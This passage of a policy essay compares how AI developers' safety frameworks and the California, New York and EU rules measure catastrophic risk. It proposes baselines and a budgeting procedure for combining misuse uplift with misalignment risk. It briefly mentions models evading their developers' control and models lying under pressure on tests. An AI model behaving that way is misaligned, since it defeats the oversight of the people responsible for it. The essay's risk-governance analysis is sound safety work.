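Anthropic weighs these benefits against its risks but doesn't subtract them from a risk figure. A developer with a risk budget might be tempted to subtract them, since marginal risk includes everything its decision changes. If its safety research makes other companies' models safer, a budget that leaves this out overstates the harm the developer does.

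Only benefits that reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe could be subtracted from the risk. A new medicine saves lives but doesn't reduce that chance, so it belongs in a cost-benefit test. If regulators already allowed for such benefits when they set the limit, subtracting them from the risk would count them twice.

A risk reduction also counts as a credit only if it results from the same decision as the risk. Suppose a developer's published research has lowered the misalignment risk from other companies' models by 0.15 percentage points, and its new model adds 0.25 points. The release's net risk is 0.25 points, not 0.10, because the 0.15 is an effect of the company's existence and would remain if the company cancelled the model. If revenue from the release would pay for further research that lowers risk by 0.015 points, the net risk is 0.235 points.

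In the August report, Anthropic accepts that it speeds up AI development elsewhere. Other developers copy its models' abilities by training on their outputs, use Claude in their own work, draw on Anthropic's research, and attract investment because Anthropic has shown what is possible. A developer that takes credit for its good influence also has to count this acceleration as added risk.

The most obvious objection is that the company claiming the credit also estimates it, and a generous estimate could bring any model under the limit. thezvi says Anthropic "cannot be objective" about its own cost-benefit conclusion.

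One reply is that developers also estimate their own risks, so the objection would rule out the whole budget, not only the credits. Outsiders can review both kinds of estimate, and a rule against credits would treat a company that shares its safety research the same as one that keeps it secret.

The reply is right that self-assessment doesn't make a credit false, but a credit is harder to check than an estimate of how well a safeguard works. A red team can show that a safeguard is weaker than the developer thought, and Anthropic's own records revealed the gap in its classifiers. No test can show how rivals would have behaved if Anthropic had not existed. Outside review might not help much under the current policy, because the topics Anthropic sets for reviewers concern its risks and redactions. Reviewers would address the benefits only if they disputed them as one of the report's key claims.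 Until someone independent can estimate a credit, a developer has a better case for reporting it next to the budget than for using it to stay under the limit.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI measured the help a model gives to makers of biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, and the acceleration of AI research against its pace in 2024. OpenAI could therefore measure one model's contributions to these two risks against fixed baselines three years apart.

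A separate clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The other developer's safeguards can therefore affect how OpenAI guards a model, even though OpenAI judges the model's danger against a 2021 baseline.

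The last condition slows a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent one. Suppose a red team needs 90 days to get past OpenAI's safeguards and two days to get past a rival's. Safeguards that last three days would still meet the condition, because they would be more protective than the rival's. Only the condition on overall risk could then stop OpenAI from weakening its safeguards that far, and whether it would depends on how easily attackers can switch to the rival's model.

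The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets several misuse thresholds at the point where a model's help results in "additional expected harm" on a severe scale. Expected harm is the measure that Anterola and colleagues propose, and "additional" makes it a marginal figure, but the thresholds don't specify a baseline. For misalignment, the company asks whether a model reasons towards its own goals well enough that nobody can rule out that it will undermine human control. This test measures a capability rather than marginal or absolute risk.

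In its February 2025 framework, Meta reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, this is the strictest comparison any of these companies makes, because it compares the model with every other available means, including rivals' models. If two developers' models can each enable the same attack, neither uniquely enables it. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for misalignment, so it gave Meta no misalignment figure to add to an uplift figure.

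xAI's August 2025 framework used test scores. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects, and they had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure. These rates say something about the safeguards and the model's disposition, but no one has a formula for turning them into a chance of catastrophe. xAI also has a criterion for overall systemic risk. On its face, such a criterion concerns a level of risk from all threats together, which is the nearest thing to a budget among these companies.

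| Company | Threat | Kind of figure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons | Increase in what attackers can do | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI research | Increase in speed | 2024 |
| OpenAI | Any tracked threat, after a rival's release | Increase in overall risk | A world with the rival's model |
| Google DeepMind | Misuse | Increase in expected harm | Not stated |
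| Google DeepMind | Misalignment | Capability | None |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Whether the model alone makes an attack possible | All other means, apparently including rivals' models |
| xAI | Dangerous knowledge and loss of control | Test scores | None |
| xAI | Overall systemic risk | Level | None |

These companies may have revised their frameworks since, and Anthropic has published five versions of its policy in 2026. But a regulator that added up entries based on these texts would be combining increases in risk measured against 2021 with increases measured against whatever Meta's rivals had released.

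### "Materially contribute" in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines catastrophic risk by a model's contribution to harm. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

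California's definition is closer to attributed risk than to marginal risk, because a model can contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway. Of the five attacks that use the model in the 1,000 imagined years, three count toward marginal risk, but all five count under California's definition if the model's help was material each time.

California's law does include a baseline for one kind of help. It excludes information that people can get in a substantially similar form from a public source "other than a foundation model" (a large, general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a rival's chatbot that would give them. This no-AI baseline for information changes over time, because new textbooks count.

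For a model that evades control, there is nothing to exclude, so the entry is the full 0.20%. Both of the developer's entries are then attributed risks, which add up to 0.7%, as before. The law doesn't require the developer to calculate this sum or set a limit on it.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same test of material contribution, so it implies the same baselines. The bill that the legislature originally passed in 2025 had a fuller test of causation. If a human attacker came between the model and the harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the attack was a foreseeable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. A substantial factor doesn't have to be a necessary one, so under that wording too, a developer couldn't escape responsibility simply by showing that the attackers had an alternative.

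These laws also cover much smaller events than the companies' own policies do. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with California's definition in a separate compliance document. An attack that killed 200 people would count under the law but probably not in Anthropic's Risk Report, so a probability estimated under one definition can't go into a budget that uses the other. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work whom thezvi quotes, complains that the compliance document has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Much of the misalignment risk in the Risk Reports comes from that internal use.

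### Risk acceptance in the EU

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lets each developer set its own risk limit. Signatories define risk tiers for each threat, mostly in terms of model capabilities, and explain which tiers they consider acceptable and what safety margin they allow. The threats they must consider include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

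The Code sets no baseline for misuse or misalignment, but the AI Act's definition of systemic risk suggests one, because it covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. An attack that criminals could carry out just as well with a search engine isn't specific to those capabilities, so the risk of such attacks doesn't count toward the misuse entry. It is unclear from the definition whether the risk from a rival's equally advanced model should also be excluded. For loss of control, the baseline is again zero.

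The Code goes further than California or New York by requiring signatories to decide whether a model's overall systemic risk is acceptable, as well as each separate risk. A developer that meets every separate tier therefore still has to justify the total. The Code doesn't prescribe a method for calculating the total, so a signatory could combine an uplift measured against 2021 with an absolute probability of losing control, without having to say that the two figures have different baselines.

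## What common baseline would work, and how is the budget drawn up on it?

A misuse uplift and a misalignment probability can be correctly added only if both are changes from the same baseline, but no single baseline suits every use of a risk budget. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much the release would change the risk. A regulator comparing developers needs the same baseline for all of them. A government deciding how much danger is tolerable needs the absolute risk, which requires no baseline. A workable budget therefore has a separate sum and limit for each question, and uses one baseline within each sum.

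### The developer's release decision

A release should be compared with the world in which the model is not released, which can be called the decision baseline. In the running example, that world contains the other developers' models but not this one. The model adds 0.25 percentage points of yearly catastrophe risk to that world, whereas it would add 0.50 to a world without AI.

The developer has to define the alternative carefully, because it could otherwise pass any limit by splitting one decision into several. Suppose 0.12 points of the model's 0.20% misalignment risk come from internal use and 0.08 from public release, which also adds 0.05 points of misuse risk. A budget for internal use would total 0.12 points. A budget for the release, drawn up once the model is already in internal use, would total 0.13. Both would pass a limit of 0.2 points, although the model adds 0.25. To prevent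 this, one budget should cover the model from the start of training, and the alternative should be not building it.

The decision baseline should also leave out models that rivals haven't released yet. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, either of which would raise misuse risk by 0.30 points over a year, and each expects the other to release within a week. Each can argue its own release matters for only seven days and enter about 0.006 points in its budget. Both then release, and together they add 0.30 points. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting competitors' expected systems could lead every company to behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

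Even if it includes only existing models, the decision baseline still lets risk creep up. Raman and colleagues think that comparing a new language model with those already available could be valuable for judging a release, but they warn that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in the overall risk from AI. For models with published weights, they go further and reject any policy that compares each release with the developer's current and previous models. A developer can't take back published weights, so each such release permanently raises the baseline for the next.

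### The regulator's comparison

A regulator that compared developers on the decision baseline would reward whoever released last. If two companies release identical copies of the example model, one after the other, the first adds 0.50 points and the second adds about 0.20, because attackers already have the first. The regulator would conclude that the second model is 60% safer, even though each model adds 0.50 points when measured against a world without AI.

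A no-AI baseline, or a fixed-date baseline with everything except AI brought up to date, is therefore better for comparisons. The regulator should also supply the base rate, meaning the yearly risk in the baseline world. If one company assumes a misuse base rate of 0.5% and another assumes 2%, the same 1.3-fold uplift adds 0.15 percentage points of risk in the first company's report and 0.60 in the second's.

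Anterola and colleagues have this use in mind. They use "harmonization" to mean a common minimum standard plus a shared way of measuring, which leaves companies free to be stricter. They found little agreement on a baseline. They classify Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as measured against a world "without generative AI", though the threshold itself doesn't mention such a world. They classify OpenAI's two cyber thresholds as having no stated comparison. Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

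A company can use both baselines at different stages. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) separates thresholds for abilities that could enable extreme harm from thresholds for training or deploying a model with safeguards. A fixed-date baseline suits the ability thresholds, since a rival's release doesn't make an ability less dangerous, and the decision baseline suits the deployment thresholds.

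### The society's limit

A limit on total risk has no baseline, because an attack is just as bad for the people it kills whether or not AI played a part. Its weakness is that it doesn't identify whose decision raised the risk. If total risk rises above the limit, the cause could be a new model, cheaper DNA synthesis or a growing terrorist movement.

Campos and colleagues propose a risk tolerance that is close to such a limit. In their example, the yearly chance that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure could be at most 10%. This limits attributed risk for all language models together, so it would include sabotage of a power grid by people who used a chatbot but didn't need it.

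Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to define risk thresholds. This applies most strongly to a limit on total risk, since no developer controls most of what contributes to that risk. Campos and colleagues want developers to consult the public, then set and publish their own risk tolerances until regulation arrives.

### Drawing up the budget

The procedure below produces all three sums from one set of estimates.

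1. Define the event, the period and the territory. For the running example, take a single event that kills at least 1,000 people, anywhere in the world, within a year. The US nuclear regulator considers people within 1 mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for the risk to the population, but Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a worldwide scope because companies provide their services globally.
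2. Choose the scope, which can be one model, one developer's models or all AI. State whether knock-on effects count, such as a rival weakening its safeguards in response.
3. Name the baseline by describing its world, including which AI models exist in it and the date of everything else.
4. Estimate the base rate for misuse before anyone estimates the uplift.
5. Convert the uplift to percentage points, using that base rate.
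6. Write down the misalignment risk in the baseline world, even if it is zero.
7. Subtract the baseline total from the total with the model or models to get the marginal sum. Compare the marginal sum and the total with their own limits.

The order of steps 4 and 5 matters because a developer that already knows its uplift can choose a base rate that makes the entry small. Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and have an expert review each scenario. To test the review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasoning behind them. A regulator could plant errors in the same way before relying on a developer's reviewers. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a risk into stages and giving each stage to a different assessor, so that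 nobody can steer the final number.

Step 6 matters even when the value is zero. A written zero is a claim that a reviewer can dispute, whereas a blank could mean either zero or that nobody considered the question. Murray and colleagues say that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline, and many analysts would leave the space blank. If they wrote zero instead, a reviewer might point out that human employees sabotage work too, or that rivals' models already carry a misalignment risk of 0.40%.

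### Three limits on the example

Suppose a regulator allows any one model to add 0.2 points, allows all AI together to add 1.0 point, and sets a ceiling of 2.0% on total risk. Here is how the example fares:

| Limit | What is compared | Result | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | The world with all the models, and the same world without this one | 0.25 points | 0.2 points | Fails |
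| All AI | The world with all the models, and a world without AI | 0.89 points | 1.0 point | Passes |
| Total | Nothing | 1.89% | 2.0% | Passes |

The developer can't release the model as it stands, even though releasing it wouldn't break either of the wider limits. The model would pass if the developer either cut the misalignment risk from 0.20% to 0.15% or strengthened the safeguards until attackers gained nothing beyond what rivals' models already give them. With either change, the model would add 0.197 points.

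These limits only illustrate the arithmetic, and they are extremely loose by the standards of other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Even the loosest of those is 2,000 times stricter than the 0.2-point limit for one model. The survey also shows little agreement on a limit that could be copied. For the transport of dangerous substances, UK authorities call a chance of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and 1 in a million acceptable. The Swiss environment office's corresponding figures for fixed installations and tunnels are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion.

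### What a single limit would have missed

A regulator with only the one-model limit would stop this release, but it would allow a series of slightly smaller ones. The other developers' models already raise risk by 0.645 points compared with a world without AI. Two further releases of 0.19 points each would stay within the one-model limit but bring AI's total contribution to 1.025 points, above the 1.0 allowed.

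If the only limit were the one for all AI, the regulator would approve the example model, which would use about 70% of the 0.355 points still available. The next developer could have almost nothing left to use, however careful it was. A limit per model shares out what remains, but crudely, because it gives the same allowance to a model that might cure diseases as to one that writes advertisements.

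The 1.0-point limit on all AI risk and the 2.0% limit on total risk are equivalent as long as the risk without AI stays at 1.00%. If that risk rises to 1.20% and AI still adds 0.30 points of misuse risk, total risk reaches 2.09% and exceeds its limit, while AI's contribution stays at 0.89 points. Because the increase didn't come from AI developers, the government could respond by tightening the screening of DNA orders instead of restricting AI. If better screening lowers the risk without AI to 0.70%, a regulator with only the total limit would let AI add up to 1.30 points, which could cancel out the entire reduction from screening.

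US nuclear regulators also limit both the increase and the total, and they can hold one company responsible for both because each plant has one operator. AI has no single operator, so if the all-AI sum rose to 1.1 points, the regulator would need a rule about who has to act. Requiring only the newest developer to cut its risk could achieve very little. In the example, if this developer's model stopped giving attackers any help, AI's contribution would fall only from 0.89 to 0.84 points, because attackers would turn to the other models. If every developer improved its safeguards until misuse risk fell from 1.30% to 1.10%, AI's contribution would fall to 0.69 points. The regulator would therefore do better to set a common standard for safeguards than to ban the latest model.

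### How much the base rate matters

The misuse entry scales with the base rate, while the misalignment entry doesn't depend on it. Take a model that makes an attack 1.3 times as likely and carries a 0.2% misalignment risk, compared with a world without AI:

| Yearly misuse risk without AI | Misuse entry | Misalignment entry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 points | 0.20 points | 0.23 points |
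| 1% | 0.30 points | 0.20 points | 0.50 points |
| 3% | 0.90 points | 0.20 points | 1.10 points |

The model is the same in each row, but misalignment makes up 87% of the total risk in the top row and misuse makes up 82% in the bottom row. The two entries are equal at a base rate of about 0.67%, so a developer that doesn't know whether the true base rate is above or below that can't tell from the budget which threat deserves more staff.

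The effect on the limits is less even. The next table keeps the example's relative uplifts, which are 1.25-fold from the other developers' models and 1.3-fold once this model joins them:

| Yearly misuse risk without AI | One model (limit 0.2 points) | All AI (limit 1.0 point) | Total (limit 2.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.204 points, fails | 0.63 points, passes | 0.73%, passes |
| 1% | 0.246 points, fails | 0.89 points, passes | 1.89%, passes |
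| 3% | 0.341 points, fails | 1.48 points, fails | 4.48%, fails |

The model exceeds its own limit at every base rate, though only just at the lowest, because misalignment alone uses up nearly the whole allowance. The developer therefore doesn't need a good estimate of the base rate to know that the model has to change. But whether the total for all AI stays under its ceiling does depend on the base rate. At 3%, the total would exceed the ceiling even without any AI, which suggests that a government should estimate the base rate before choosing a ceiling.

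Published base rates for biological attacks differ by less than this, but the difference still affects the budget entry. The summary page for Righetti's report starts from a 0.1% yearly chance of a lone-attacker epidemic, while the full report starts from 0.15%. Applying the summary page's sixfold increase to each would give entries of 0.50 and 0.75 percentage points, so a difference of 0.05 points in the base rate changes the entry by 0.25 points.

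The 0.3% baseline from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey covers more than Righetti's lone attackers, so it ought to be higher. Forecasters in the later survey by Parry and colleagues also differed widely about a similar outbreak in 2028, so a median hides much of their disagreement.

The base rate also has to describe the same people as the uplift trial. If novices account for 0.10 percentage points of the 1.00% base rate, and trained groups and states account for the rest, a 1.3-fold uplift measured in a trial of novices adds 0.03 points. Applying that ratio to the whole 1.00% adds 0.30 points, which assumes that AI helps a state weapons programme as much as it helps a novice.

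### When to refuse the conversion

Sometimes it is better to leave a threat out of the sum and give it its own limit, because the evidence can't support a base rate or an estimate of how uplift changes it. Anterola and colleagues stop at this point for biological weapons, and describe their method there as a diagnostic that identifies the missing evidence. A threat may also need its own limit because, like automated AI research, it isn't tied to one way of causing harm.

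The base-rate table suggests a more general test. The developer can compute the sum with the lowest and the highest base rate that reasonable experts would defend. If the verdict is the same, the conversion is good enough for that decision, even if the entry is very uncertain. If the verdict changes, it depends on the choice of base rate, and the developer should not rely on the sum. If experts really do disagree by as much as 0.1% to 3%, the example's one-model sum passes this test and the all-AI sum fails. A misalignment rating given only as a word such as "low" also fails, unless someone assigns the word a range and the verdict is the same across the whole range.

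A regulator could set separate limits, for example by requiring that no model make novices more than 1.2 times as successful as they were with 2023 tools and that no model carry a misalignment risk above 0.1% per year. Each team can then work in the unit its evidence supports. The developer also can't use a fall in its misuse entry, such as one caused by a rival's careless release, to make room for a more dangerous model.

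The drawback is that nobody knows how much risk the two limits allow together. A 1.2-fold uplift adds 0.02 points if the base rate is 0.1% and 0.60 points if it is 3%. With the 0.10 points allowed by the other limit, the total could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.70 points. The base rate is still uncertain, but that uncertainty now affects the regulator's choice of limits instead of the developer's sum.

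Two separate limits in percentage points avoid this, but they are less flexible than a joint one. Under separate limits of 0.1 points each, a model with 0.05 points of misuse risk and 0.14 points of misalignment risk fails, while a model with 0.10 points of each passes, even though the first model adds less risk in total. Both models would pass a joint limit of 0.2 points. With separate limits, the developer of the first model would have to work on misalignment even if the same effort could remove more risk from misuse. The US launch industry replaced its three separate limits with a single one, but it could estimate all three dangers.

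The developer can also add up the threats it can convert to the common baseline, list the others as not estimated, and hold back part of the limit for them. For example, if the limit is 0.2 points and 0.05 is reserved for biological weapons, the other entries have to fit within 0.15. This follows Koessler and colleagues' principle that a threshold should be stricter when it covers fewer risk scenarios. The size of the reserve is a guess, but leaving the threat out of the sum without a reserve treats its risk as zero.

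### Testing published proposals

No published proposal appears to set numerical limits on both the risk that one AI model adds and the total risk, though several contain part of the procedure. Anterola and colleagues calculate harm in dollars per year against a named baseline, but they cover only marginal harm, include no entry for misalignment, and say that their calculation doesn't determine release decisions. Campos and colleagues set an overall tolerance and provide a way to divide it, but they don't separately limit the risk that one model adds. Meta's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assigns the highest risk level to models that uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and the lower levels according to the amount of uplift, so every level is based on marginal risk.

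Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* comes closest, since it calls for an absolute assessment of each threat and sometimes a marginal one, but it does not satisfy most of the seven steps. It defines "catastrophic" by its plain meaning, sets no time period, names a fixed-date baseline only for novel weapons, and contains no base rates or numerical limits.

These gaps could be filled without changing the policy's structure. A deeper difference is how the policy combines the two kinds of assessment. The procedure above requires a model to pass both the marginal limit and the total limit. Anthropic's policy requires a marginal analysis only if the industry-wide risk is high and the company wants to use the comparison to justify going ahead. A low marginal risk can therefore help to justify a high absolute risk, and nobody has to check the marginal risk when the absolute risk is low.

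Suppose Anthropic's "high" begins at 1.0 point of industry-wide risk. The industry-wide figure in the example is 0.89 points, so a developer with this policy could release the model without any marginal analysis, even though the model breaks the 0.2-point limit. If the base rate were 3%, the industry-wide figure would be 1.48 points, and the procedure would reject the model on all three counts. Under the policy, the developer could still argue that its own 0.34 points were small compared with the risk from everyone else, and could release the model if the board and the trust that helps oversee the company approved. That approval is a real obstacle, and the company would also have to publish its reasoning, but neither requirement limits the amount of risk.

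Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from its systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A single developer can't avoid the risks from other companies' systems, but a regulator could reduce them. The industry-wide assessment partly makes up for this, and Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its marginal contribution is small. The blogger thezvi, often a critic of the company, likes that its August 2026 report covers both.

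A serious defence of Anthropic's structure is that if only careful developers obeyed a limit on all AI, they would stop when the industry reached it while careless ones carried on. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. A single company can sensibly commit to the one-model limit because it controls whether it meets that limit. The all-AI and total limits need an authority that can bind every developer. Anthropic similarly thinks its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided whether their safety arguments were adequate.

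*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* includes the unsolved question of how to measure risk in a way that is comparable between developers and reflects how it builds up across the industry. It classes this as a shortcoming in implementation, not a lack of scientific consensus. That is fair for the baselines, which developers could already state, but too optimistic for the base rates, because there is still very little evidence from which to estimate them for the rarest attacks.
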